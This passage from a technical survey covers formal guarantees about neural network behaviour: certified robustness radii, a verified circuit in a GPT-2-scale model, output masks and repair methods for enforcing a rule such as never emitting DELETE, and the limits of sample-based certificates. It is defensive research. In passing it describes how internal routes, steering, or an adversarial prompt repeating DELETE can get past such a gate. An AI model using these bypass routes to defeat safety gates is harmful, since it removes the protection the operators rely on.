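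Projection also weakens the first property, since a circuit that always scores the right quotation mark above the wrong one may still score a comma above both. This matters less for a prohibition, such as requiring that DELETE never rank first. Proving that one particular permitted token always outscores DELETE is enough, so an engineer could use those two tokens as the only candidates.

### Deriving the certified radius

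In a model without a final rescaling step, the score of token t is a linear function of the final residual-stream vector r:

score(t) = uₜ · r + bₜ

Here uₜ is the output vector for that token and bₜ is a constant. Suppose the circuit chooses y and the rival is t. Write w = u_y − uₜ for the difference between their output vectors. The margin is then

m = w · r + b_y − bₜ

Adding η to r changes the margin by w · η, which is the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Each ηᵢ can be anything between −ε and ε, so an adversary would pick −ε wherever wᵢ is positive and +ε wherever it is negative. Every term then lowers the margin as much as it can, and the total reduction is

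ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

The quantity ‖w‖₁ is the L1 distance between the two output vectors. The decision survives every allowed shift exactly when m > ε‖w‖₁, so the largest shift that the prompt can tolerate, its certified radius, is

ρ = m / ‖w‖₁

With several rivals, ρ is the smallest of these ratios. For example, if w = (2, −1, 0.5) and the margin is 0.7, the radius is 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.2. The shift (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2) lowers the margin by exactly 0.7, which produces a tie.

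This formula gives the exact radius because every step from the final vector to the scores is linear. Somani's earlier models used BandNorm, a piecewise-linear substitute for normalisation, and the verifier could complete a proof only if the whole region of shifts stayed within one linear piece. On a retrained copy of the toy model, the verifier returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even at ε = 0.001, although no one had found a shift that changed a decision. A copy without normalisation passed at every ε tested, up to 0.01.

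### Why the discovered circuits failed

Somani first tried to extract a small circuit from the trained model and verify that circuit. A search pruned the model's connections on a development set of prompts, and Somani then tested the selected circuit on fresh prompts, which served as a gate. The rules were fixed in advance, and no gate could be reused after anyone had seen its results.

In three rounds of this, sparse circuits that made no errors on the development data answered 247 of 256, 255 of 256 and 511 of 512 fresh prompts correctly. Most research on circuits would count these scores, between 96 and 99.8 percent, as a success, but a single wrong answer is enough to refute the claim that a circuit is correct on all such prompts.

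After the bracket circuit repeatedly missed a single prompt, Somani changed the search's selection criterion from the fewest edges to the largest worst-case margin. The bracket circuit then passed its gate, but it contained all 144 attention heads in the model. The quote circuit still missed one prompt, so the attempt ended there under the rules.

Both tasks need the same algorithm: find the opening mark and copy its type. A few heads produced this simple behaviour on nearly every prompt, and the prompts where they failed lay close to the circuit's decision boundary. Many heads outside the sparse circuit probably each add a little to the margin, which matters only when the margin is small. Keeping all of them makes the circuit exact, but also far too large for a solver and almost useless as an explanation.

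Sampled tests can miss such failures even when every step of the computation is readable. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) studied a restricted kind of transformer whose trained weights convert into Python code. One program had to label each number in a short list with how often it occurs. It scored 100 percent on its test set, but a solver found that it failed on a list of seven 4s. The program correctly counted seven but output six, because no training example had required the answer "seven" and the output layer had no label for it.

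Lee and colleagues then ran a second model with the same configuration on all 335,922 permitted lists, and it got 42 wrong. After they added larger counts to the training data, five retrained models answered every list correctly, which proves the claim for all permitted lists of up to seven numbers. They could fix the training data because they could tell from the code what it lacked. Somani's sparse circuits did not provide that information, so the next step was to change the model.

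### Removing normalisation

Somani's starting model already differed from GPT-2 in two ways. Its attention used sparsemax, which turns scores into shares like softmax but is made of linear pieces and gives many positions a share of exactly zero. Its MLPs used LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. On OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, this model had a validation loss of 3.1969, compared with 3.1340 for a GPT-2 trained the same way.

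Normalisation was harder to replace. Several substitutes made training diverge, and the best of them, BandNorm, raised the loss by 0.184 when Somani added it to the standard model. Baroni and colleagues had already shown that GPT-2 models can do without normalisation after some further training, so Somani tried removing it instead. Each normalisation step divides by a measured spread, which Somani gradually replaced with a fixed constant over the first 3,400 steps of a 5,000-step training run. Somani then multiplied these constants into the neighbouring weights, which removed all 25 normalisation steps from the model.

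This step raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. That is 0.0716 higher than the standard GPT-2's loss, and nearly all of the difference comes from sparsemax.

### Replacing attention heads with programs

Somani next replaced the heads in the quote circuit with program heads, which avoid the products of unknowns that make ordinary attention hard for solvers. In a program head, a small fixed program selects which earlier positions to attend to, using only the tokens' identities and positions. Two learned matrices still determine what the head reads at those positions and what it writes into the residual stream. Once the prompt is known, the attention shares are constants, so the head's output is a linear function of its input.

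Somani accepted a program if the resulting decisions were right on every listed prompt, whether or not its attention pattern matched the original head's. In the toy model, the positions the accepted programs attended to overlapped with those of the original heads by 69 to 88 percent. Using programs also left the solver with far fewer constraints. Each edge of the toy quote circuit took about 113,000 logical constraints to encode with BandNorm, 66,000 without it, and 31,000 when program heads were also used.

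Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced far more heads, but to a looser standard. They could substitute programs for up to 30 to 40 percent of a model's heads without significantly degrading its performance on other tasks. In GPT-2, many of those programs attend mainly to the first token, and the heads easiest to replace seem to contribute little. Average performance can stay high despite many small errors, but a single error on the listed prompts would have invalidated Somani's proof, which is part of the reason that it covers only one short circuit.

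### Retraining without a new bypass

A new program head does not fit the surrounding weights perfectly, so the model needs some further training. Somani found in the toy model, which has only about 8,000 parameters, that this training can defeat the purpose of the design. Ordinary retraining restored the model's behaviour, in one run almost perfectly, but the remaining weights had learned to do the task without the program. This can happen because training rewards correct answers regardless of how the model computes them.

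Somani next penalised the model for succeeding while individual program heads were switched off. The heads became important, but part of the mechanism moved into another head downstream. In the third attempt, the training procedure switched the heads off singly and together, in both the full model and the extracted circuit. Somani still had to replace the new head with a program too and extract the circuit again. Such penalties only discourage the routes that the training procedure tests.

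At GPT-2 scale, Somani used a restriction that makes a new route impossible. Training could change only the matrices through which the program heads read and write. All other weights stayed frozen. To see why this works, write the output of a program head at one position as

output = W_O W_V (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …)

The shares a₁, a₂ and so on come from the program, x₁, x₂ and so on are the residual-stream vectors at the earlier positions, and W_V and W_O are the trainable matrices. Removing the head sets this output to zero. It makes no difference then what the matrices contain, because nothing else in the network uses them. Since all the other weights are unchanged,

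trained model without its program heads = untrained model without its program heads, on every input

Any answer the trained model can produce without the program heads was therefore available before training. The identity can be verified without test prompts or a solver, and it holds for all inputs of any length. It is the study's only universal statement about the whole GPT-2-scale model.

Somani published a cryptographic hash of every frozen parameter, so a reader can check that the weights stayed frozen. A hash is a short code that changes if even one number does. The prompts have hashes too, so a reader could also detect if anyone later removed an inconvenient prompt.

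The guarantee is still narrow. It does not limit the routes the frozen model already had, and it does not determine what the program heads learn in training. Their matrices could learn to pass on something other than the type of quotation mark, and only the check of the finished circuit addresses that.

### What was verified

The finished circuit has three edges, which run from the token embedding to the first layer's MLP, from that MLP to a program head, and from the head to the output scores. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) reports a string-closing circuit of broadly the same shape in a model trained with most of its weights set to zero.

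The declared domain consists of 1,280 prompts, and the circuit has all four properties on it:

- It agrees with the reference program on all 1,280 prompts and passes every invariance check.
- Each edge has 640 prompts on which removing it changes the decision. That is what one would expect if cutting the chain anywhere leaves the circuit giving the same answer to every prompt.
- The decision is robust at ε = 0.01. The smallest certified radius on any prompt is 0.01515.

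The complete check took 66.61 seconds. For each prompt, the verifier converts the weights to exact fractions and works out whether each LeakyReLU neuron has a positive or negative input. It can then reduce the circuit to two exact scores, or to a linear function of η for the robustness check. Somani compared this shortcut with a full encoding on eight prompts and got identical results.

By this point the solver has nothing left to search for, and its part takes no measurable time. For the discrete properties, the proof amounts to running a small circuit on 1,280 prompts in exact arithmetic. Somani makes the same point about the toy tasks, where plain enumeration would have been enough to establish agreement. The robustness proof goes beyond enumeration, but only around the final vectors of the listed prompts. The proofs cover no unlisted prompts, and checking the 10²⁰ four-token prompts mentioned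 earlier would take more than 100 billion years at about 0.04 seconds each.

The compact proofs for small transformers avoided that problem by covering many inputs with one argument. A similar proof might be possible for the program head, because many prompts share the same attention pattern, but Somani did not attempt one.

The model was also somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was 25.57, compared with 24.67 for the version without normalisation that it was built from. Standard GPT-2's perplexity, calculated from its loss, is about 22.97, so the complete construction raised perplexity by roughly 11 percent.

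### The route that was already there

The finished model still answers 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly without its program heads. The identity above shows that training cannot have created this ability, so the frozen weights already contained a second way to get the right answer, and the verified circuit had been built alongside it.

Even if the full model is right on every prompt in the domain, the program heads are therefore decisive for only 24 of them. This is consistent with the proof that every edge is necessary, because that proof is about the circuit running by itself, with the second route deleted.

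A spare route is harmless or even useful for quotation marks. For a safety rule, its effect depends on how the engineer uses the circuit. If the program heads carry out file deletion and the engineer plans to switch them off whenever deletion is forbidden, a second route like this one would leave the ability about 98 percent intact. If the program heads are instead the gate that suppresses DELETE, an existing route could break the rule by favouring DELETE strongly enough to outweigh them. The identity rules out a route that training creates during calibration, but not one that was already there.

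### From the circuit to the running model

The formal proof covers the extracted circuit, with the rest of the network set to zero. Somani measured how well the whole model agrees with the reference program by running the model on 1,280 prompts. This is a good check for those prompts, and it accounts for rounding, but it doesn't guarantee robustness or give a reason to expect the same behaviour on other prompts.

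The certified radius could in principle connect the isolated circuit to the full model. If the final vectors of the two differed by less than the radius in every entry, the full model would have to make the same choice between the two quotation marks as the circuit. The available numbers make this look very unlikely. In the last layers, the spread that Somani measured while removing normalisation was about 0.303, twenty times the smallest radius, and most of the network that produces this activity lies outside the circuit. A difference of that size might still leave the choice unchanged, because it need not point in the harmful direction, but Somani's proof cannot rule out that it does.

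For the DELETE gate, this kind of certificate would bound c(x) only when the rest of the network is deleted, and it would not bound r(x) at all.

### What lies outside the domain

The 1,280 prompts are all the development and gate prompts from the final round of circuit discovery. Somani used this same set to select the programs, train the matrices and verify the circuit. The proof holds for these prompts, but Somani never tested the finished circuit on a fresh gate, the kind of test that the discovered circuits had failed, and makes no claim about how it would perform on one. The solver also found a counterexample outside the domain, so the circuit does not always close quotation marks correctly.

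If the engineer of the DELETE gate let only listed prompts reach the model, the guarantee would be sound, but the product would be nearly useless. A domain defined by a rule, such as all prompts of up to 200 tokens that lack the approval code, would be more practical, but the prover could not check the prompts one at a time.

Quote closing is also as easy to specify as the tasks in the compact proofs. Somani's essay *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* aims for claims closer to safety, such as that a pathway cannot bypass a guard.

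### Proving what an edit does to the whole model

No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although Somani has released the code and the verification record for every prompt. The most direct response is *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, by Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026). They call Somani's work the closest to their own, but object that it certifies a description of a circuit without establishing how editing a model affects its behaviour. They aim to prove that an edit removes one skill and preserves another for every input in a region.

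Uddin and colleagues' largest exact result is for a transformer with two heads, a residual stream eight numbers wide and inputs of six tokens. Its attention uses simple thresholds in place of softmax. The edit switches off one head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the attention heads, or only the MLP, would have left the skill in place. To cover all token sequences at once, they let each position hold any weighted mixture of the token vectors, a set that includes every real token. The solver proved both removal and preservation, even under small shifts of the token vectors.

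This result, unlike Somani's, is a theorem about the whole edited network on every input it accepts. But the network is tiny. The solver timed out when the researchers doubled the width to 16 and used eight tokens, even without any shifts. GPT-2 Small has a width of 768 and accepts 1,024 tokens.

For a somewhat larger model with ordinary softmax and normalisation, two layers deep and 64 wide, they switched to linear bound propagation. It certified removal of the skill for shifts of up to 0.0091 in each entry of the token vectors, while attacks first succeeded at 0.03. Changing one token moves the vectors by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance, so the certified range includes no other prompt. Somani's radius of 0.01515 is not comparable because it applies at the other end of the network, but it may also be too small to reach a second prompt.

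Uddin and colleagues also prove that testing cannot replace such a certificate. Any finite set of test inputs from a continuous region leaves gaps, and three extra ReLU neurons can produce a spike of activity that lies inside one gap and is exactly zero everywhere else. An edited model with these neurons retains the skill in that gap, but its outputs on every test match those of a model from which the skill has been removed. This holds even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier results, provided the choice is deterministic and the tester cannot inspect the weights.

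They built an example that passed a grid of 40,401 test points but failed the solver's check. Ordinary training can produce the same problem by accident. Among 160 small trained networks with four or five inputs, they found three in which a skill survived an edit that had passed a full grid of tests and another 1,000 random ones. The regions where the skill survived took up less than about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

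The theorem applies to the continuous regions around the prompts, not directly to a finite list of prompts, which a tester can run in full, as Somani did. The practical difficulty is similar for any set of prompts that is defined by a rule and too large to run in full.

Uddin and colleagues tested one more property that would suit the DELETE gate. They ran two copies of the edited network on inputs that differ only in a forbidden feature and used the solver to find how far the outputs could diverge. In the threshold transformer the maximum divergence was exactly zero, so the feature provably has no effect on the edited output. In a toy network whose skills were deliberately entangled, the edit removed the skill, but the feature could still move the output by 10 points, down from 63. Checking only that the forbidden answer never wins would have missed this remaining influence.

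## Guarantees that hold by construction

The proofs described so far need a bound on what the rest of the model contributes, and that bound makes them long or loose. An engineer can avoid needing this bound by enforcing the rule in the last step of the computation, because no other part of the model acts after that step.

### A two-line proof

Let h stand for the whole network and g for a final step that maps anything it receives into a permitted set P. Then g(h(x)) is in P for every prompt x:

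1. By design, g(s) is in P for every s.
2. Whatever h computes from x is one such s, so g(h(x)) is in P.

The proof does not depend on the weights of h, so it is equally short for a model with ten parameters and one with a trillion. It requires only that the output of h has the right form. In practice, g should also handle the "not a number" values that numerical overflow can produce.

For the DELETE gate, g can be a mask on the output scores. An ordinary program searches the prompt for the approval code and, if it finds none, replaces DELETE's score with −∞. DELETE then cannot rank first as long as one permitted token has a finite score. The rule also holds when the model samples tokens, because a score of −∞ gives a probability of exactly zero. The original gate could fail because it subtracted 10 points from DELETE's score, and other heads could add more than 10. The mask discards that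 score, so their additions have no effect.

An engineer can build this guarantee into the weights if the ban has no exceptions. Suppose DELETE's output vector is zero and the token has a constant score b. The final rescaling limits the length of the final vector to some R, so a permitted token t with output vector uₜ always scores at least −‖uₜ‖R. Any b below this value prevents DELETE from scoring highest on every input. In GPT-2 Small, R is about 28 if one ignores the learned scaling, so b = −30 is low enough when uₜ has length 1. An exception for prompts with the code is much harder, because the output layer receives only the final vector. Earlier layers would have to encode in that vector whether the code is present, and the engineer would have to prove that they always do so correctly.

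### One layer further in

Suppose the engineer instead places the gate just before the last block. Let s be the residual-stream vector as it leaves the gate, B(s) what the last block adds to it, and w the difference between the output vectors of a permitted token and DELETE. Apart from the final rescaling, the margin is

w · s + w · B(s)

The gate can overwrite part of the stream so that the first term is always 10, but it cannot fix the second term, which depends on trained weights. If the last block contributes −12 on some prompt, the margin is −2. The engineer therefore needs a sound bound on w · B(s) for every stream the gate can let through.

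Removing DELETE's output direction from the stream doesn't solve this. GPT-2 Small's stream has 768 dimensions, and fixing w · s constrains only one of them. The other 767 may still contain whatever led the earlier layers to promote DELETE, and the last MLP can read it and write DELETE back. The last block's attention heads can also copy it from earlier positions, so the gate would have to act at every position. Each additional block between the gate and the output adds another term like B, which depends on the terms before it.

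Inside a network, too, subtracting is weaker than overwriting. Uddin and colleagues work out the difference exactly for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Deleting a group of neurons removes their whole contribution, whereas lowering their inputs by s leaves a remainder:

Σⱼ vⱼ · ReLU(zⱼ(x) − s)

Here zⱼ(x) is the input to neuron j and vⱼ is its output weight. The remainder is guaranteed to be zero only if s is at least as large as any input these neurons can receive, so the engineer needs a bound on those inputs. A stronger push can also undo the effect of a weaker one. Suppose three neurons have inputs 5, 4 and 1 and output weights 1, −2 and 4, and the forbidden skill is on whenever the total is positive. Before any push the total is 5 − 8 + 4 = 1, so the skill is on. Lowering all three inputs by 1 gives 4 − 6 + 0 = −2, which turns the skill off. Lowering them by 4 leaves only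 the first neuron active, with a total of 1, so the skill is on again.

Steering, which adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations, also had side effects. In one toy network, the certified radius of the skill meant to survive fell from 0.0996 to 0.0656 as the steering strength rose to 16. In a small transformer, no steering strength removed one skill while preserving the other.

### Layers that correct the answer

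*Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) adds a final step of this kind to classifiers. Each rule constrains the order of the output scores when the input meets a condition, which can be anything a program can check. The DELETE rule fits this form because it requires at least one permitted token to score higher than DELETE if the prompt lacks the code.

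If the network's scores already satisfy the rules, the layer leaves them unchanged. Otherwise it looks for a consistent set of comparisons between scores that satisfies the rules. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from the higher score to the lower one, the set is consistent exactly when the arrows form no cycle. The layer then redistributes the existing scores to match these comparisons, keeping the network's first choice whenever the rules allow it. If the rules contradict each other on some input, the layer gives no answer.

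The main example is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the advisory "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest of the five scores. Suppose the scores are 100, 900, 300, 140 and 500, with "clear of conflict" first. The layer can reorder them as 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, so that "clear of conflict" no longer has the lowest score and the second advisory still has the highest.

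Before correction, 36 of the 45 networks violated at least one rule. With the layer, all 45 satisfy the nine rules that can be written in this form, and their test accuracy is 100 percent. A rival method that trained networks to comply reached about 94 percent. The test labels came from the original networks, so the 100 percent score shows only that the layer never changed the top advisory on a test input.

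The layer's running time hardly depends on the size of the network. It added 0.77 milliseconds to an image classifier with 1 million parameters and 0.82 milliseconds to one with 24 million. But the time increases with the number of outputs, because the layer has to sort them. For a language model, a mask takes less computation. It is also stricter, because the self-correcting layer reuses the old scores, so DELETE may end up in second place with a high score, and a model that samples at random would eventually choose it.

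If the output is a list of numbers y rather than a choice, g can project it onto the permitted set. For a single rule a · y ≤ b, the projection is

g(y) = y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / ‖a‖²

A projection layer leaves a compliant y unchanged and moves any other y to the nearest compliant point. When several rules apply at once, the layer usually has to solve a small optimisation problem on every run. Leino and colleagues cite earlier work that used such layers to keep controllers stable.

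### Repairing a network over a region

Provable repair changes the network itself so that it satisfies a rule on chosen inputs. The proof then has to account for the surrounding weights.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a weight in a ReLU network does two jobs. It affects which neurons are on, and it affects what the active neurons compute. They separate the jobs by making two copies of the network. The first decides which neurons are on, and the second computes the output with those settings. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output at any given input is a linear function of the change. In one of their examples, the output is −0.5 at input 0.5 and −1 at input 1.5, and changes Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ to three parameters give

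N(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂

N(1.5) = −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄

Suppose the rule requires the first output to be between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Setting Δ₂ to 0.6, Δ₃ to 1.2 and Δ₄ to 0 gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.1. A linear-programming solver finds the smallest change that satisfies the rule, or proves that no change to that layer can.

The same method can cover infinitely many inputs. The on/off settings divide a region into pieces on which the network is linear. If a linear function satisfies a linear rule at the corners of a piece, it satisfies the rule throughout the piece, so the solver needs to handle only the corners.

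Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an image classifier with 727,626 parameters that had correctly classified 18.6 percent of 752 difficult photographs. The repair took under nine minutes, and the classifier then labeled all 752 correctly. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 points for fine-tuning. They also repaired a digit classifier so that it gave the right label to every point on 100 lines, each running from a clean image to a foggy version of it. Their method for finding the pieces on which a network is linear handles regions of one or two dimensions. The expected number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ for m neurons and n dimensions, and even one token vector of GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions.

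Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, leave the original weights unchanged and add a patch to the output. In their example, the output must lie between 0 and 2, but the input (0.9, 0.9) gives 2.6. The network is piecewise linear, and on the piece containing that input it computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1. Adding −½x₁ − ½x₂ lowers the output to 1.7 at this input and to at most 2 anywhere on the piece. A second small network confines the patch by equalling 1 on the piece and falling to 0 a short distance outside it. Pieces that do not touch the repaired one keep exactly the same outputs, and neighbouring pieces that satisfied the output bounds still do.

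No later layer can undo this patch, but the patch adds to the output instead of replacing it, so the proof relies on an exact formula for the original network on that linear piece. A transformer with softmax attention has no linear pieces, so neither this method nor the region repair of Sotoudeh and Thakur applies to it directly.

Recent work on transformers proves less. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repair BERT and DistilBERT, two transformers that classify text. They report that earlier provable repairs of transformers changed only the final classification layer, which has 1,536 weights in these models. Their method changes the layer before it, which has about 590,000. A solver adjusts that layer, using a linear approximation, until the model labels each of 47 to 108 misclassified texts correctly with a margin of at least 1. For those texts, the guarantee therefore shows no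 more than running the repaired model on them would.

Each repaired text also gets a certified radius, which is its margin divided by twice a Lipschitz constant for the last two layers. On sentiment classification, the average radius was 0.222 for DistilBERT and 0.020 for BERT. Random shifts first changed a label at 25 to 400 times the certified radius. But the radius applies to the vector that enters the repaired layer, so a prover would have to bound all the earlier layers to find out which other texts it covers.

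The repairs generalised to some extent. In the sentiment task, DistilBERT's accuracy on new adversarial texts rose from 22.3 to 69.0 percent, but its accuracy on ordinary texts fell from 98.2 to 91.4 percent. On a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on ordinary texts fell from about 99 percent to between 84 and 86 percent.

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a baseline method that covers a region of real inputs. For each input to be repaired, it bounds the features that the earlier layers compute for all similar inputs. A solver then adjusts the final layer so that the answer is the same for every feature vector within those bounds. However, the bounds depend on every layer before the last and are likely to loosen as the network gets deeper.

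### Transformers compiled from a program

Compilers extend correctness by construction from the last step to the whole network. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, wrote the compiler PARAT after running into the limits of Tracr. Tracr uses a separate residual-stream dimension for every possible position in the text, and an operation that combines two positions needs on the order of n³ parameters for texts of n tokens, or about 43 million for 350 tokens. PARAT can instead store a position as a single number.

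Pan and colleagues compiled a program into a transformer that decides whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has at most three variables. The transformer has seven layers and about 5 million parameters, and handles up to 20 variables and 88 clauses. It writes out trial assignments token by token and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction, as the standard DPLL algorithm does.

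The correctness proof follows the program. DPLL is known to be correct, and Pan and colleagues show that the transformer's written steps match those of DPLL. A corresponding pattern of weights computes each operation in the program within a known error. The length of such a proof depends on the program rather than on the number of inputs. Six variables already allow more than 10⁵⁶ possible formulas, so no one could prove this claim by running the model on each one.

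The main source of error is attention. The program needs heads that read only the best-matching positions, but softmax gives every position some weight. PARAT multiplies the attention scores by a constant β to widen the gap between the best match and the rest. If the best match leads each of 350 other positions by 1 point before scaling, the others together get less than a millionth of the attention with β = 20, but about 97 percent with β = 2.5. In tests of eight values between 2.5 and 20, longer formulas generally required a larger β.

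The theorem is about the design, so it holds for the actual weights only if the compiler is also correct. The evidence for that comes from tests, in which the compiled model solved all 102,000 formulas. Models that Pan and colleagues trained on formulas with 6 to 10 variables were right more than 99.8 percent of the time on new formulas in that range, but got much worse as the number of variables rose above 10.

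Pan and colleagues mention adding compiled parts to trained language models only as an opportunity. Their proof would not apply unchanged, because it assumes that the residual stream contains only what the program wrote. A trained model writes to every dimension, so it can alter the program's variables or reduce the margin by which the best-matching position outscores the others. An engineer could reserve some dimensions for the program and set every trained weight that writes to them to zero. The program would then run as designed, except that normalisation divides all dimensions by a shared quantity, so the trained part could still rescale the program's values.

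Even if that were solved, the proof would cover only c(x), since the trained part would still add r(x) to the output scores. For the guarantee to cover the output, the final step would have to follow the reserved dimensions alone. This would amount to the same mask, except that a compiled program, rather than ordinary software, would check for the approval code.

Training can also produce a circuit that someone has written down in advance. Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, trained two-layer transformers to add 1 to a binary number. A known program does this by copying a bit, working out whether a carry reaches it, and flipping it if so. To look for each of these three steps, they ran the model on two inputs, moved the activity along one direction from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the program predicts. For 16-bit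 numbers, the prediction was right in 96 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent by chance. The three steps were in the layers the program predicts. When they replaced the last step of the program with a wrong one, the prediction for that step was right only about half the time.

This is good evidence that the model contains something close to the program, but a proof about the program does not apply to a model that differs from it in 2 to 4 percent of swaps. The model's perfect test scores do not prove that it handles every longer number correctly either. In the 24-bit task, a carry passes through the lowest 20 bits only if all of them are 1, which is true of about one number in a million, so the test set of 25,000 numbers probably contained no such case.

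The carry is also an example of information that outlasts the step that uses it. Swapping it after the second MLP still had the predicted effect in 92 percent of cases, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the residual stream. The figure was only 69 percent at the attention step in between, so the second MLP may partly recompute the carry. A gate that blocked the carry at one point could miss it, whether it persists in the residual stream or is recomputed later.

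### What the last step can see

The two-line proof works only for properties that g can decide from its inputs. A mask can receive the prompt, the scores and the text written so far, which is enough to enforce "never emit this token" and some rules about longer outputs. For example, to stop the model from writing "DELETE" as "DEL" and then "ETE", g has to keep track of the text and block any token that would complete the word. It must also always leave at least one permitted next token.

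Even then, the theorem covers only the text the model writes, not what happens to the files. A model that cannot write DELETE will write its next choice, which may be a command that overwrites the file with an empty one. Leino and colleagues note that many safety rules state only what a network must not do and leave the network to learn the right answer in training. To protect the files themselves, an engineer can move g into the file system and have it refuse every operation that destroys data.

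A rule such as "never help with harm" is different, because whether a passage about chemistry helps someone do harm depends on its meaning, who reads it and what that person already has. The last step could consult a trained classifier and block whatever it flags. The two-line proof would then hold, but P would be the set of texts the classifier does not flag, and the proof does not show that those texts are harmless. Uddin and colleagues state the same restriction for their certified edits. Every skill they remove has a computable definition, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks, and they acknowledge that real harmful capabilities often have none.

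## Certificates that rest on samples or typical-case estimates

An engineer who can't enforce a rule in the last step or prove it for every input can still gather evidence about how often it fails. Researchers offer several kinds of evidence, some of which they call "certificates". These weaker guarantees differ in which inputs they cover and what assumptions they require.

### What a clean test shows

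Suppose the engineer of the DELETE gate draws n prompts independently from a fixed distribution, none of them with an approval code, and the model never outputs DELETE. If the true failure rate is p, a result this clean has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a test of n sampled prompts produces no failures, the engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. Three million prompts without a failure put the rate below one in a million. A single failure among them would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million. If the engineer then repaired the model, the next test would need new prompts, because the repair would have been aimed at the old ones.

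This is a claim about an average over the chosen distribution. A service that handles a billion such prompts a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The rate is also a poor guide to prompts that someone searches for. In an earlier example, a prompt that repeats DELETE forty times overpowered the gate. If the test draws forty-token prompts uniformly from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of drawing this one is 10⁻²⁰⁰, but anyone can type it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that attacks such as jailbreaks can make very rare inputs common. Testing a thousand times as many prompts would lower the limit to one in a billion, but the attacker's prompt would still work.

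### Reading a certificate

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) attaches machine-readable certificates to the blocks of language models. For each block, the software stores a replacement, runs it on the original block's recorded inputs and measures how far the two outputs differ at each token. The certificate lists the largest error, the average error and three kinds of coverage. Activation coverage is the share of tokens with an error of at most 0.01. Loss coverage is the share of the model's loss that falls on tokens whose loss changes by at most 0.001. Path coverage is the share of tokens for which discrete choices, such as attention masks, match exactly. A block usually passes if activation coverage reaches 94 percent and loss coverage reaches 90 percent. The certificate also contains hashes of the stored files, so anyone can confirm that they have the right files and recompute every number.

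On GPT-2 Small, the average error across two prompts was about 2 × 10⁻⁷. For TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, Andric used four short prompts totaling 90 tokens and ten harder ones totaling 251. Across its 22 blocks, the lowest average activation coverage was 94.5 percent. Three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B also passed. When Andric replaced all of TinyLlama's blocks at once, its perplexity on the ten harder prompts stayed at 253.16, changing by only 0.00006.

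Each replacement in these experiments has the same architecture as the original block and a direct copy of its weights, so the errors come only from numerical differences between two programs that evaluate the same formulas. High coverage therefore shows that Andric reimplemented the blocks accurately, but it doesn't explain any more of the computation. These figures would be remarkable if the replacements were simpler than the originals.

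The framework also includes a theorem, which Andric checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. It is the composition inequality from the discussion of error growth, in which later blocks magnify the errors of earlier ones. To apply it, a prover needs a bound εᵢ for each block such that

‖replacementᵢ(x) − originalᵢ(x)‖ ≤ εᵢ for all x

The measurements give εᵢ only for the vectors that arose on the traced prompts. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't check whether the premises are true of TinyLlama. Andric acknowledges this and describes the certificates as empirical summaries.

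The theorem also requires a Lipschitz constant for each block. For five of TinyLlama's blocks, Andric's bounds on this constant range from 160,000 to 600,000. Multiplying the error of 0.002 in the first block by the constants of the other four gives a bound of about 6 × 10¹⁸, even if the remaining blocks magnify nothing. When Andric ran TinyLlama with selected blocks replaced, the largest error was 2.13.

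| Part of the record | What it establishes | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | The files are the ones that Andric measured | None |
| Error and coverage of each block | Two implementations of the block agree closely | Tokens of the traced prompts |
| Perplexity with all blocks replaced | The two models predict these texts equally well | Ten prompts |
| Lipschitz bounds for five MLPs | Each MLP magnifies a difference at most 1,100 to 1,900 times | A ball of radius 1 |
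| Theorem checked in Lean | If all blocks meet their bounds, the total error has a known limit | All inputs, provided that the premises hold for all inputs |

Andric also certified an edit meant to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests. Scaling one MLP's output down to a third raised the number of refusals from 0 to 3 out of 12 harmful prompts, and the model still answered all 12 harmless ones. Andric identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, even 12 successes out of 12 would only put the failure rate below about 22 percent, and only if the prompts were a random sample, but Andric wrote them by hand. The certificate usefully makes the experiment easy to repeat, but the result is still only a measurement on 24 prompts.

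### Bounds that allow rare exceptions

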